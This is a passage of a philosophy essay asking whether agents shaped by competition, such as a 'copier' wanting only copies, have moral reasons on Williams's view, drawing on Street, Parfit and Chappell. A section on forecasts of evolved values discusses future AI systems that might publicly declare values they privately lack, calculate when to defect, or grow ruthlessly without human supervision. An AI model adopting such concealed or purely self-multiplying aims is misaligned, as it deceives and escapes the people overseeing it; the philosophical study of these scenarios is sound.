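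A Humean can accept some of this conviction. She can condemn Caligula, as Williams condemned the man who mistreats his wife, and say that everybody else has reason to help his victims. She can add that real tyrants are not like him. They want admiration, fear death, love somebody and tell themselves stories about justice, so their own values usually give them some reason to stop. But she can't say that Caligula himself is overlooking something. Whether that is a serious loss depends on what one thinks of Parfit's claim that the aim is truth and not influence, and it will matter most to people who already share Dworkin's conviction. A Kantian needs more than the conviction, because she has to show that Caligula is incoherent. The copier is a harder case for her, because Caligula enjoys his victims' suffering *as* suffering and so must at least be interested in their point of view, whereas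 the copier needs no interest in it beyond predicting what they will do.

Street allows one exception to contingency. She has argued that constructivism itself follows from every possible evaluative standpoint, because her evolutionary argument against realism uses only assumptions that anyone would accept. Guardo disagrees. He imagines a believer called Shannon, who either does not judge scientific hypotheses by simplicity and explanatory power or thinks that one shouldn't draw a conclusion that would make one severely depressed. Street's argument gives Shannon no reason to become a constructivist. Guardo thinks that this does little harm, since actual realists accept the standards in question. But if he is right, Street's approach yields no conclusion about reasons that binds every possible agent.

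Walden suggests that Korsgaard and Street both overlook internalised norms, which lie between rationality in general and an individual's particular values. When Igor arrives at a museum, he joins the queue without weighing up the benefits or thinking of walking past it. He has internalised a norm, much as a speaker internalises the grammar of a language, and he couldn't drop it just by deciding to. Walden argues that such norms can help determine which judgements about reasons are correct for a person, although they differ from one society to another.

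If he is right, the bargainer may have more reasons than it thinks. An agent that wants only the gains from cooperation, but has grown up among people who keep their promises, could have absorbed promise-keeping as Igor absorbed queuing. It might then have a reason to keep a promise to someone who can no longer reward it. The copier could also acquire such reasons if it lived among others in that way for long enough. But nothing in the story requires this, and a copier that follows its neighbours' norms only when they lead to more copies has learned to use those norms without adopting them as its own.

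## Whether agents shaped by fitness have moral reasons on Williams's view

On Williams's view, agents shaped by competition can have moral reasons, even though the copier, which competition also produced, has none. An agent's reasons depend on what is in its S, regardless of how it got there. A love of one's partners that spread because it helped ancestors leave descendants is as good a starting point as a love learned from a wise teacher.

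We can conclude that such agents have no moral reasons only if we also assume that competition leaves nothing in S except concern for oneself or one's lineage. That assumption is about how selection works, and whether it is true depends on the conditions under which selection happens.

### A village and a port

Suppose creatures meet in pairs. A creature that helps loses 1 unit of fitness, and its partner gains 3. Some of the creatures have a motive to help whoever they meet, and the rest don't. Two helpers who meet gain 2 each, two non-helpers gain nothing, and a non-helper who meets a helper gains the most, 3.

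Which type spreads depends on who meets whom. Let r be the chance that a helper's partner is also a helper, minus the chance that a non-helper's partner is a helper. On average, a helper gains 3 times its chance of meeting a helper, minus 1 for the help it gives. A non-helper gains 3 times its own chance of meeting a helper, which is usually lower. The helper's advantage is therefore 3r − 1 per meeting, so helpers spread if r is above one third and dwindle if it is below. The general version is Hamilton's rule: selection favours help when r times the benefit exceeds the cost.

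In a village, helpers mostly meet relatives and old friends who are helpers too. If 75% of a helper's partners are helpers, compared with 25% of a non-helper's, then r is 0.5, and helpers gain 1.25 units of fitness per meeting while non-helpers gain 0.75. In a port, where strangers come and go, the figures are 60% and 40%, so r is 0.2, and helpers gain 0.8 while non-helpers gain 1.2. If half of each population are helpers at the start, r stays the same, and every creature gets another 10 units of fitness from the rest of its life, then after a little over a hundred generations about 99% of the villagers are helpers, compared with about 1% in the port.

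Selection for fitness produced both outcomes by the same rule, but only the villagers still have a motive to help. If that motive is concern for their partners, then on Williams's view they have moral reasons to help them. The creatures in the port have no such reason unless something else in their motivational set leads to one.

The example refutes the premise, because it shows that competition doesn't always remove a motive to help others. It doesn't show that this motive must be concern for them. Fitness here depends only on acts and their effects, so a villager who helps out of love is as fit as one who helps for personal gain, if they help equally often. Villagers who care have an advantage only if caring makes them help more reliably, or if others can recognise and prefer them.

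The origin of a motive doesn't matter in the opposite case either. If an engineer designed a creature to want nothing but copies of itself, the creature would have no more moral reasons than the copier, even though competition hadn't shaped it.

Suppose a villager moves to the port. Its motive puts it 0.4 behind the non-helpers at each meeting, so it will probably leave fewer descendants than they do. But its S hasn't changed, so it has the same reasons to help its partners as it had at home. Competition in the port can make agents with moral reasons rarer, but it doesn't take away the reasons of those who remain.

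### The carer and strangers

On Williams's view, the carer has moral reasons towards its partners, because their illness and pain already move it. Strangers are a harder case.

Wilson (2016), in *Internal Reasons and the Limits of Philosophy*, describes Williams's view in terms of an "extendible" motivational set, which lies somewhere between the motives people can find in themselves by introspection and the motives they would have if every error, bias and gap in their knowledge were removed. Some extensions are easy, since most people's motives change at once when they learn a fact that almost anyone in their situation would want to know. Others are out of reach, and Wilson says that, for Williams, no simple extension of the motives of Aztecs or samurai would have changed how they treated captives and peasants. She also cites Nagel's remark that he could give up restaurants and donate the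 money to charity, but that doing so would take a conversion.

How far the carer's concern extends depends on what the carer cares about. If it responds to suffering but has only seen partners suffer, then learning that a stranger suffers in the same way, and picturing this clearly, will probably move it, and so it has a reason to help. If instead it is loyal to particular individuals, as a father may be devoted to his own children and have no interest in children generally, it may picture the stranger's illness perfectly and still not be moved.

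Williams allows both kinds of motive in S. If the carer's ancestors almost never met strangers, the two motives would have led to the same acts and the same number of descendants, so selection couldn't have favoured one over the other. Knowing that competition made a creature into a carer therefore doesn't tell us whether it has moral reasons towards strangers, and we would have to find out what motivates it.

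Markovits would call the second carer's loyalty arbitrary, since strangers are rational agents too. But Williams's examples of deliberation don't require an agent to justify loving some individuals and not others. If the carer is bothered by the difference, it can start deliberating from there, but otherwise Williams has no grounds for saying that it has a reason to help the stranger.

### The bargainer and the sensible knave

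Williams ends *Internal and external reasons* with questions about free riders, people who enjoy a shared good without helping to provide it. He doesn't try to solve the free-rider problem, but he gives an internalist's answers to these questions, and they cover most of what there is to say about the bargainer.

Williams holds that we can define kinds of rationality that are not purely egoistic, and kinds that involve more than finding means to ends, but none on which what is rational for a person to do is independent of her existing motives. So we can't show in general that someone with only egoistic motives is irrational in not pursuing other ends, though we might be able to in special cases. He adds that irrationality is not typically what is wrong with egoists.

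Suppose ten bargainers live beside a river. Each would gain 3 from a flood wall and lose 1 by doing a day's work on it, and the wall will go up if at least seven of them work. If a bargainer is reasonably sure that too few others will turn up, it has no egoistic reason to work, because there will be no wall either way. If it is reasonably sure that enough others will turn up, it also has no such reason, because it will get the wall anyway. It has an egoistic reason to work when the wall depends on its own contribution, or when it has reason to think so. With these numbers, an egoistic bargainer should work if it puts the chance that exactly six others will turn up above one in three.

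Williams then says that many other motives could make it rational for people to contribute, if they aren't purely egoistic. Some people vote because of what voting expresses, although they know their vote won't change the result. Others reason from a sense of fairness that somebody has to do the work and there is no reason to leave out anyone in particular, so everybody should do it. Someone who thinks this way can have a reason to work even if her own day's work makes no difference to the wall. In answer to his eighth question, Williams says that having such motives isn't irrational in any sense in which the question is intelligible. So a fair-minded neighbour who works on the wall isn't making a mistake, and neither is the bargainer who stays at home because enough others have turned up.

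On Williams's view, the bargainer has no moral reasons, even while it behaves well. If breaking a promise would ruin its reputation, it has a reason to keep the promise, but only because keeping it is to its own advantage, not because the other party has a claim on it. It no longer has that reason when cheating would benefit it more.

David Hume discussed a similar character in 1751, in *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals*. His "sensible knave" agrees that honesty is a good general rule but thinks the wisest person follows it while taking advantage of the exceptions. Hume admitted that it would be hard to satisfy anyone who thought this reasoning needed an answer. He said that a man who feels no reluctance at the thought of villainy has lost a considerable motive to be good. He added that knaves are often tempted too far and get caught, and that even a successful knave gives up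 his peace of mind and integrity for things worth much less.

For Williams, whether these considerations give the knave reasons depends on his subjective motivational set, S. The risk of getting caught gives any bargainer a reason to be careful, unless the risk is small and the prize is large. The appeal to integrity works only on someone who would value integrity after thinking it over. Many human knaves probably would, because few people care only about gain, as the bargainer does.

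Hume's point about getting caught may matter more than it first appears, because it is hard to cheat only at the right moments. Millidge (2025), in *Transcript of Beren Millidge's Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, suggests that values such as "thou shalt not steal" are rules of thumb. People can't work out in every case whether theft would benefit them, so they condense what generally happens to thieves into a simple rule. A bargainer with limited foresight therefore has an egoistic reason to make a habit of honesty. If the habit becomes so strong that the bargainer stops checking whether honesty benefits it, it has internalised a norm, as Igor did with queuing. If it also comes to think that it owes the other party something, its reason to keep a promise could be moral.

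A bargainer that could calculate every case correctly would never need the habit. Millidge thinks such agents could still build something like a civilization, but would not have values in the sense moral philosophers mean. They would only keep calculating the best time to defect, though he allows that the answer might be "never". In that case they would always have a reason to cooperate, but their partners might never find out that the reason was not a moral one.

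### The copier's one aim

The copier may have strong reasons to be gentle, because victims can fight back and neighbours can help it multiply. But it has those reasons only because gentleness helps it make copies, so they disappear whenever harm would produce more.

Deliberation might still seem to give the copier a reason to spare some of its victims, because it can settle what would satisfy a vague aim, and "more copies of itself" is vague. Must a copy have the same body as the original, the same memories, or only the same aim? If the copier decided that any creature that thinks as it does is a copy, some of its victims would be copies, and it would have a reason to spare them.

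But nothing in the copier's S supports such a generous answer. Selection doesn't favour it either, because a copier that looked after rivals as if they were its copies would leave fewer copies in the narrower sense. Even a copier that accepted the generous answer would spare its victims only because they counted as copies, not because they would suffer, so it still wouldn't have a moral reason.

Wilson proposes changing Williams's view so that a reason one person gives another must belong to somebody's motivational set, but not necessarily the receiver's. On this view, when the victims tell the copier to stop because it is hurting them, they are presenting a reason that is internal to them. She also thinks that moral reasons exist to protect people from one another, so we should expect these reasons to feel like impositions.

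This describes well what the victims are doing, and it lets Wilson call what they present a moral reason. But it doesn't give the copier a reason in Williams's sense. A critic can also raise Williams's own objection to external reasons and ask why a reason that belongs to the victims should count in favour of the copier doing anything. Williams's verdict on the copier therefore stands, unless one has already rejected his condition on reasons.

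### Having no reason and having one that loses

So far the creatures in the village and the port have either had a motive to help or lacked it. Real motives vary in strength, and selection may weaken a motive without removing it. In the port, r is 0.2, so selection favours help that gives the partner 3 if the helper loses less than 0.6. A creature there may therefore keep enough concern to give a lost stranger directions, which would lose it 0.1, but not enough to share its food, which would lose it 1.

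On Williams's view, this creature still has a reason to share its food, because its concern for others extends to a partner who is hungry as well as to one who is lost. The creature's own need to eat outweighs that reason. A neighbour without any concern for others has no such reason, but both keep their food, so someone who watched only their meals couldn't tell them apart.

The two creatures would behave differently in other situations. If food became plentiful, the creature with some concern for its partner would start to share it, while its neighbour would share only if it stood to gain. The first might also regret not having helped, or look for an easier way to help. An adviser could appeal to something that already mattered to it by reminding it that its partner was hungry.

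Wilson discusses Williams's version of the painter Gauguin, who leaves his family to develop as an artist. On her reading, he sees that there are good moral reasons for a father to stay with his wife and children, but he can't accept them as decisive. The copier could leave a family just as readily, but it would have no reason to stay for their sake. So an agent that always does harm may still have moral reasons that are always outweighed.

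### Whether a motive's history undermines it

If a villager learns that its concern for others spread because 3r was greater than 1, does it still have a reason to help its partners?

Williams excludes motives that depend on false beliefs, and some evolved motives do. Selection might have made a creature tend to believe that anyone it grew up with is its sibling. If it is devoted to a companion only because of this belief, and the belief is false, the devotion gives it no reason. But the villager cares about its partner because the partner is kind and makes it laugh, and nothing in the evolutionary explanation shows that the partner isn't kind or funny. The villager has learned why creatures like it are common, which it probably had no opinion about before.

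A villager might also believe that love detects some special worth in the partner that exists whether or not anyone cares. If the villager loved its partner only because of this belief, and the belief was false, the love would give it no reason. But most love doesn't depend on a theory like this.

Motives can also fade without any false belief, a worry that Queloz finds in Williams's work of the 1980s. A follower of Aristotle could think that his own virtues fulfilled human nature, but modern people are more likely to see their dispositions as one set among many that human nature allows. A villager might similarly lose heart on realising that it would have cared about nobody if it had been born in the port. Its concern might then disappear, and on Williams's view its reason would disappear too. But no sound deliberation would have required the change, so losing the concern would be more like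 tiring of a song than correcting a mistake.

Williams's later answer to this worry depends on the motive's use to the agent. The arithmetic about r shows how the villager's concern helped its ancestors leave descendants, but the villager may not care about that. If it doesn't, the arithmetic gives it no reason to keep its concern or give it up. It would be more relevant that the villager wants friends it can trust, and that creatures who cared only about their own advantage couldn't be such friends.

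The bargainer can understand all this too. If villagers can recognise carers and treat them better, the bargainer has a reason to become a carer, perhaps by taking a drug that would make it one. But it can't become one just by thinking about the advantages, because they are reasons to take the drug, not to love anyone. Similarly, on Queloz's reading of Williams, people who try to talk themselves into valuing truthfulness because it is useful have no other reason to value it. If the bargainer did take the drug, it would have moral reasons from then on, on Williams's view, even though it had acquired them for selfish motives.

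### Which motives competition might leave

If moral reasons depend on what agents care about, they could disappear as the agents who have them die out. Williams wrote that "the preservation of ethical value lies in the reproduction of ethical dispositions", a remark that Queloz extends to reasons. So on Williams's view, a forecast of which motives competition will favour is also a forecast of whether future agents will have moral reasons.

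The philosopher Nick Bostrom warned in *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) that unrestrained competition might eliminate agents who value things like play and love for their own sake, because such activities take up resources that a rival could use to multiply. The economist Robin Hanson was more specific in *On Evolved Values* (2021), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He expects that, with enough further selection, our descendants will know directly that they simply value having more descendants. Whether biological or artificial, they would be close to copiers.

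Hanson's main reason is that environments change, and an agent that knows what it is aiming at can adapt more easily than one with a jumble of habits and desires. Suppose the creatures in the helping example have half their meetings in the village and half in the port. A creature that always helps gains 0.5 on non-helpers in the village and loses 0.4 to them in the port, so it is ahead by 0.05 on average. A creature that wants only descendants helps only in the village, so it is ahead by 0.25. The constant helper survives this competition only if it has some other advantage worth at least 0.2 per meeting.

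Millidge's account suggests where such an advantage might come from. He argues that competition produces cooperation, because groups that cooperate are stronger than individuals who don't, and that many human values exist to keep cooperation stable. He thinks this requires conditions such as roughly equal power, repeated dealings, good memories, enough communication, and limits on how well agents can calculate. If calculation takes a lot of effort, or if villagers remember who abandoned them in the port, the constant helper may do better. But Millidge also says that future AI systems might calculate so well that they wouldn't need values. One commenter on the talk adds that affection among machines needn't include humans, so even if competition produced agents that care about others, they might not care about us.

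Hanson later changed his mind "somewhat". In *More On Evolved Values* he compares the conscious mind to a press secretary, whose job is to make a good impression on others. Agents might privately know that they want only descendants while publicly declaring other values, which show which coalitions they belong to. He concludes that evolved values may look less alien than he first thought. On Williams's view, it matters a lot whether the declared values can move the agent. If they are only for show, they aren't part of its S, and the agent still wants only descendants. But Hanson also thinks that close monitoring would leave less room for a gap between declared values and decisions, and an agent that had to live by its declared values for long enough might come to care about them.

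Competition may also favour single-minded growth in other ways. Carlsmith (2025), in *video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, discusses the "strategy-stealing assumption", which he credits to Paul Christiano. On this assumption, agents with good values have no built-in disadvantage, because they can gather resources exactly as ruthless agents do and differ only in how they use them at the end. Carlsmith thinks it may well be false. "Locust-like" agents, which want only to grow and consume, would burn up a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, while agents who wanted to do something with the galaxy would not. Good agents may also refuse to lie or steal, and they may have vulnerable people to protect. Even where copying a ruthless strategy would work, a carer might have to override its moral reasons repeatedly to do so.

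Selection by people may work differently from selection in the wild. *The Selfish Machine* compares the development of AI to the domestication of animals, in which breeders with foresight can select for traits such as docility. Even a ruthless market might therefore not favour selfish systems, though the paper accepts that AI systems competing and reproducing without human supervision could be very dangerous. On Williams's view, however, docility isn't enough to give a system moral reasons of its own. A system that wanted only to obey would have a reason to spare a stranger if its owner told it to, but none if the owner didn't care.

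Selection also acts on groups and cultures. Vallinder (2023), in *Longtermism and Cultural Evolution*, argues that competition between groups drove the rise of large-scale cooperation, and asks whether the future will favour values such as patience. More patience would give bargainers more reason to cooperate, because they would care more about future dealings, but it wouldn't make them carers. In their essay for Forethought, Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that liberal and egalitarian values may have spread because societies that held them did better economically, and that if so, there is no reason to expect the trend to continue once human labour has lost its economic value.

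All these forecasts depend on how much competition there will be. Hanson's prediction assumes that selection continues. He thinks the only way to avoid the outcome he predicts is to stop evolution or slow it drastically, which would take a strong civilization-wide government. He doubts this would be worthwhile, because he expects a civilization that stopped changing to decay. Carlsmith is also afraid of such control, but he thinks the best futures would need a good deal of it, at least to keep locust-like agents from becoming powerful.

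## Whether such agents could recognise external moral reasons

If externalism is true, the copier has a reason to spare its victims however many copiers competition produces. But agents might have no way to discover a reason that doesn't depend on what they care about.

Even the carer's belief may be true without being knowledge. The carer judges that a partner's illness is a reason to help, and Parfit and Scanlon would say that it is right. But it makes this judgement because ancestors who made it left more descendants. If the opposite judgement had led to more descendants, the carer would probably make that one instead and feel just as sure of it.

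### Darwin's bees and Street's lions

Charles Darwin came close to this problem in *The Descent of Man* (1871). He thought that any animal with strong social instincts would acquire a conscience once it was intelligent enough, though not necessarily one like ours. If people had grown up under the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. Victorian reviewers objected, as Mogensen (2014) recounts in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*. Frances Cobbe complained that his view reduced the moral sense to the "provincial prejudice" of one little world.

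Street (2006) makes a similar point with other animals in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that the situation called for killing another man's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them. If we had evolved more like social insects, we might value our own survival only insofar as it helped the community.

On Street's account, selection acts on simple tendencies, such as the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its chicks, rather than implanting finished moral opinions. These tendencies influence what people later judge when they can reflect and talk. She cites the pattern of human judgements as evidence. People nearly everywhere think that someone's kindness is a reason to be kind in return, and that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. Hardly anyone thinks kindness is a reason to harm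 the giver, though logic doesn't rule that out. She admits that the evolutionary details are speculative, and makes her argument conditional on the outline being right.

### The Darwinian dilemma

Street argues against realism about value, the view that some truths about value and reasons hold independently of anyone's evaluative attitudes. Parfit's and Scanlon's externalism is a view of this kind.

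1. Selection has had an enormous influence on what people judge to be reasons.
2. According to realists, there are truths about reasons that don't depend on anyone's evaluative attitudes.
3. Either the pressures of selection bear some relation to these truths or they bear none.
4. If they bear none, selection pushed our judgements in directions that had nothing to do with the truth. It would then be an extraordinary coincidence if most of our judgements were correct.
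5. If they bear some relation, it must be that selection favoured ancestors who could grasp the truths.
6. But that is a scientific hypothesis, and it is a worse one than the hypothesis that certain judgements spread because of the behaviour they produced.
7. So realists must either accept that most of our judgements are probably mistaken or defend a poor piece of science.

Street illustrates step 4 with someone who sets out for Bermuda and lets the wind and tides steer the boat. The boat might reach Bermuda, but only by luck. A realist may reply that people can steer, because they can reflect on their judgements and correct them. Street agrees that reflection has changed people's values a great deal, but nobody can assess all their judgements about reasons at once from the outside. People test some of these judgements against others, so if selection distorted the whole set, it also distorted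 the judgements they test with.

Step 6 compares two explanations of why people value their children's lives. The first, which Street calls the tracking account, is that the judgement that these lives matter is true, and ancestors did better by grasping this truth. The second, her adaptive link account, is that ancestors who made the judgement looked after their children and so had more surviving descendants. The second is simpler, because it doesn't mention independent truths about value. It is also clearer, because a creature that fails to notice a fire may burn, but it is unclear how failing to notice a truth about reasons could hurt it. And it explains more, including why people tend to favour their own group over outsiders. Many people now think this tendency is unjustified, so a realist can hardly say that it spread because it was correct.

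In the village and the port, whether a moral judgement spreads does not depend on whether it is true. Suppose that each helper's motive comes with a judgement that a partner's hunger is a reason to share food. The judgement then spreads through the village and all but disappears from the port. If it concerns an external reason, it is true in both places or false in both. But the calculation uses only the cost of helping, the benefit and r, so it gives the same result whether the judgement is true or false. An investigator who gave the judgement a 50% chance of being true would learn nothing about its truth by surveying the village, because she would expect near-total agreement whether or not the villagers were right.

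Street considers the reply that our grasp of reasons might be a by-product of some other ability, as our talent for astrophysics surely is. She answers that if this other ability has nothing to do with truths about reasons, then a sophisticated faculty for grasping them arose by fluke, which she finds as implausible as the human eye arising by fluke. If the ability already includes a basic grasp of reasons, the realist still has to explain how that grasp evolved. The comparison with the eye is weaker if general intelligence is enough to recognise reasons, as some of Parfit's remarks suggest, than if recognising them takes a specialised faculty.

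Pain may look like an exception, since it seems bad whatever anyone thinks of it, and selection clearly gave us the ability to notice it. Street answers that some patients, after certain drugs or operations, report the same sensation as before but no longer mind it. If that sensation still counts as pain, it is hard to see why it gives them a reason to stop it. If it doesn't, then pain is bad partly because the sufferer reacts against it, so its badness depends on an evaluative attitude. Parfit could accept much of this, since he too thinks agony is bad only because the sufferer dislikes the sensation. And even if pain is an exception, a creature like the copier learns from feeling it only that its own agony matters, not that someone else's gives it a reason.

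Street concludes that realism is false, not that our moral beliefs are mostly false. She avoids the dilemma by holding that truths about reasons depend on the attitudes that selection helped to produce.

### Parfit's evolutionary replies

Parfit discusses arguments of this kind in the second volume of *On What Matters*. He compares asking us to defend our normative beliefs without assuming any of them to a despot ordering people to show that a clock is right without assuming anything about the time. Nobody could do it, but that wouldn't show that the clock was wrong.

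Parfit also offers an evolutionary explanation. He suggests that human beings survived because of their ability to respond to reasons, as cheetahs did because of their speed and giraffes because of their long necks. This is most convincing for reasons to believe things. Someone who takes fresh tracks as a reason to think that a lion is near will outlive someone who doesn't, and this ability might later extend to mathematics and ethics. But an agent can reason very well about what is true and still lack the premise that another creature's suffering counts. So Parfit's suggestion would explain how the copier became so clever, but not how it could learn that it should stop.

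Parfit's other reply is that many of our moral beliefs weren't advantageous, so natural selection didn't produce them. One likely example is the belief that the suffering of people on another continent matters as much as the suffering of neighbours. Anyone who acts on it gives away food and money that her own children could have used. Parfit needs this reply because he grants that if evolutionary forces had produced most of our normative beliefs, this would count strongly against the view that we hold them in response to their intrinsic credibility, meaning whatever about the beliefs themselves makes them worth holding.

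Chappell (2012), in *Knowing What Matters*, thinks Parfit should never have conceded this. The concession makes moral knowledge depend on an unsettled question about prehistory, so a discovery about early humans could show that nobody knows cruelty is wrong. And if selection didn't cause a belief, some other natural process did, such as upbringing or culture. On Parfit's own account, truths about reasons cause nothing, so no natural process produces beliefs *because* they are true. Chappell therefore sees no ground for distrusting selection more than these other processes. Parfit says a belief isn't suspect merely because it helped a community flourish, and Chappell thinks the same should hold for beliefs that helped individuals.

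In the third volume (2017), Parfit answered that we don't know enough about the other possible causes of our beliefs to assume that they are all unrelated to the truth. He thought evolution would have given us the same beliefs whether or not they were true. He imagined a hypnotist who tosses a coin to decide whether to make someone believe that incest between siblings is wrong. If we learned that we had acquired the belief this way, we could no longer simply assume that it was true.

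The hypnotist example is a good reason not to rely on that one belief without checking it. But Parfit's test is too strict for his own theory. If truths about reasons have no effects, then any natural cause would have produced the same beliefs whether or not they were true. Reasoning would be his best example of a different kind of cause. Someone who follows a proof believes the theorem because each step preserves truth, even though the theorem doesn't cause anything. Moral reasoning may work similarly, but a proof only establishes its conclusion if its premises are true. If selection supplied the premises of a moral argument, the original worry applies to them.

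### Agents that hold only advantageous beliefs

Parfit's claim that many moral beliefs weren't advantageous is about human history. Even if it is true, it doesn't help with imagined agents who, by stipulation, make only those judgements about reasons that help them multiply. The stipulation rules out any disinterested concern for strangers in their past. So by Parfit's own concession, there is a strong case for denying that these agents, including the carer when it is right, respond to the credibility of what they believe.

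The stipulation may be too strict to fit real competition. Selection acts on a judgement only through behaviour, and Street assumes, in a note, that creatures tend to act on their evaluative judgements. If a judgement can leave an agent unmoved, as Foot and Shafer-Landau think, a copier could believe that it ought to stop copying, yet still make just as many copies. Selection wouldn't remove that belief unless merely having it used up time or energy.

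The copier would still need a source for the belief. It might learn it from its victims, much as a colour-blind person can learn from others which berries are red. But the colour-blind person can check that other people agree and that the berries they call red are the ripe ones. The copier has no similar check on its victims. It knows that selection shaped their moral judgements too, and that they want it to stop. It could reasonably discount their testimony as self-interested, even if what they say is true. Whether it would act differently if it believed them is a separate question.

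Chappell's own view leaves more room for knowledge, because he denies that a belief's causal origin alone can undermine it. He thinks some psychologies fit the truths about reasons. An agent with a fitting psychology takes the badness of pain as a starting point, just as it expects the future to resemble the past. If it reasons well from there, its true beliefs can be knowledge, whatever made its mind that way. Its particular judgements are not lucky guesses just because it was lucky to acquire such a mind.

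On this view, the carer can know that its partner's illness is a reason to help, even if it makes only advantageous judgements. The copier can't know that it has a reason to stop, because it has the wrong starting point, and that would be true even if an engineer had made it. Chappell also says that a fitting agent notices when the same consideration appears in a case that looks different. The carer that is devoted to particular partners fails to do this when it sees no reason to help a stranger with the same illness. Its belief about its partner is true, but it may not understand why, which would weaken its claim to moral knowledge.

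Street objects that a realist who reasons like this is like someone who insists she has won the lottery, because there are countless coherent systems of value and hers is probably not the correct one. Chappell replies that lottery tickets have equal chances because a random draw picks the winner, but no draw settled whether pain is bad. He sees no reason to give "pain is good" the same odds as "pain is bad". The investigator in the village learned nothing because she started out only 50% confident that hunger matters. If she had started out thinking it very probably matters, she could have concluded that village life tends to produce reliable judges of whether it does.

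Vavova, in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking*, reaches a related conclusion by asking what the evolutionary story is supposed to prove. If it shows only that we can't defend our moral beliefs without relying on some of them, the same is true of perception, because we can't check our senses without using them, and the result is a general scepticism that doesn't depend on evolution. If the story is supposed to show that our moral beliefs are probably wrong, it has to show that the advantageous beliefs differ from the true ones, and nobody can show that without some idea of which moral beliefs are true. For example, we can say that selection misled people about outsiders only because we already think it is wrong to discriminate against them.

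Her argument defends the copier's view as much as the carer's. If the copier learns why it values copies, the explanation alone gives it no reason to think it is mistaken. People who think that suffering matters can see that the copier has gone wrong, but they do so by relying on their own moral views. The copier could give Chappell's reply to Street, and say that it finds "copies matter" far more probable than "suffering matters". Chappell accepts that wrong views can have the same structure as the right one, but thinks that this shouldn't trouble us. The shared structure doesn't make the carer's belief false or its reasoning poor, but it does mean that the carer's confidence is no evidence of its reliability, because a copier would be equally confident.

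### Whether everyone would agree under ideal conditions

Mogensen thinks that arguments like Street's fail when they depend on the premise that natural selection didn't favour moral beliefs for being true. He finds the worry about bees more serious, and compares our moral outlook to a whale's tail. Whales have horizontal tails, unlike fish, because they descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down, not because horizontal tails suit them better in the water. If our moral outlook is a similar accident of ancestry, an intelligent bee would disagree with us because it had different ancestors. Mogensen argues that this disagreement should reduce our confidence in our moral views, because we aren't entitled to privilege our own intuitions.

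Parfit also argued that if we had strong reasons to think that other people would deeply disagree with us even under ideal conditions, we would have to believe that only we could recognise truths about reasons. "How could we be so special?" he asked. He therefore defended a convergence claim, that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant non-normative facts, used the same normative concepts, understood and carefully considered the arguments, and were free of distorting influences. He hoped to support this by showing that the best versions of Kantian, contractualist and consequentialist ethics agree.

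Smith expects rational agents to want the same things, whereas Parfit's claim is about what people would believe. Parfit uses this claim to defend our ability to recognise reasons. If it is false, the copier may still have a reason to stop, but humans would be less justified in claiming to know that it does.

The copier meets most of Parfit's conditions. It knows whom it hurts, and it follows the arguments better than most people. If it produces copies without thinking them worth having, it may have no normative beliefs at all, and then it doesn't disagree with anyone. But a copier that values its copies does disagree, because it thinks that their number matters and that its victims' pain doesn't. The convergence claim then depends on whether its desire for copies is a distorting influence.

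If a motive counts as distorting because selection produced it, then the carer's affection is distorting, and so is most people's love for their children. Removing every such motive would leave the copier with no aims, and people with little to care about and few convictions to reason from. Any agreement among the agents that remained would be little evidence of what the carer or the copier would think.

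Suppose instead that a motive is distorting if it leads an agent away from the truth about reasons. The copier's desire is then distorting, unlike the carer's affection, at least if Parfit is right about suffering. But the claim that undistorted agents would agree becomes nearly empty, because anyone who disagreed with the truth would automatically count as distorted. A society of copiers could also use the same rule to dismiss the carers. Agreement secured this way can't reassure us that we are reliable about reasons.

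The most useful test for a distorting motive is whether it damages an agent's thinking by standards that don't already assume an answer about reasons. Greed distorts a factory owner's judgement if it makes him avoid reading about the river he pollutes, or accept a bad argument because it is convenient. Some selected motives do distort people's thinking, and a real copier might benefit from not picturing its victims too clearly. But the copier in the story knows all the facts and has considered all the arguments. By this test its desire for copies isn't distorting, so the copier is a counterexample to any convergence claim that covers every possible agent.

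Parfit didn't need his claim to cover every possible agent. He thought that merely possible disagreement was a much weaker challenge than actual disagreement, since we can have an ability that we might have lacked. Chappell doubts that this difference matters here. Disagreement between two real thermometers is evidence that one is faulty, while disagreement with an imagined thermometer is not. But when both sides have reasoned flawlessly from different starting points, their disagreement doesn't suggest that either has made a mistake, so it doesn't matter whether the other side exists.

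The disagreement would no longer be hypothetical if competition produced the near-copiers that Hanson forecasts and they still thought, after flawless reasoning, that only descendants mattered. Parfit's convergence claim would then be false of the agents alive at the time. Any remaining carers would have weaker grounds for claiming to know that a stranger's pain gives them a reason, although they would have learned nothing new about pain. Chappell's view avoids this odd result, because the carers' own psychology would not have changed. Mogensen would say that they should have been less confident from the start, because they could have worked out that creatures with different ancestors would disagree with them.

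## Whether agents without moral reasons can act wrongly or be blamed

If Williams is right and the copier has no moral reason to stop harming others, its victims can still run away, fight back and hate it. They may also want to say that it is acting wrongly and is to blame, but it isn't obvious that either can be true of an agent with no reason to behave differently.

### Three claims and the copier

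The example of Hitler in the Stanford Encyclopedia entry showed that three attractive claims conflict. Applied to the copier, they are:

1. Moral requirements bind every agent that can understand them, whatever it wants.
2. If a moral requirement binds an agent, the agent has a normative reason to comply with it.
3. An agent has a normative reason to do something only if sound deliberation from its motives would lead it there.

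If morality requires the copier to spare its victims, the copier has a reason to spare them. But no deliberation from its motives would lead it to spare them, so it has no such reason.

The three claims would be compatible if every agent had motives that led to morality. Korsgaard, Markovits and Smith hope to show that rationality guarantees this. If their arguments fail and agents like the copier are possible, we must reject at least one of the claims.

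| | Gives up the claim that | Does the copier act wrongly? | Does it have a reason to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foot (in 1972) | requirements bring reasons | Yes | No |
| Finlay | reasons depend on motives | Yes | Yes, but the reason doesn't matter to it |
| Parfit and Scanlon | reasons depend on motives | Yes | Yes |
| Harman | requirements bind everyone | No, though it is terrible | No |
| Joyce | requirements bind everyone | No, because nothing is morally wrong | No |

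### Wrong without a reason

Foot's argument starts from Kant's distinction between two kinds of imperative. *In Defence of the Hypothetical Imperative* describes a hypothetical imperative as one that applies only to people with certain desires or interests, and a categorical imperative as one that tells people what to do regardless of what they want. If you advise someone to try the north bank for trout and then learn that he hates fishing, you withdraw the advice, but you don't withdraw "you shouldn't lie to her" when you learn that he doesn't mind lying.

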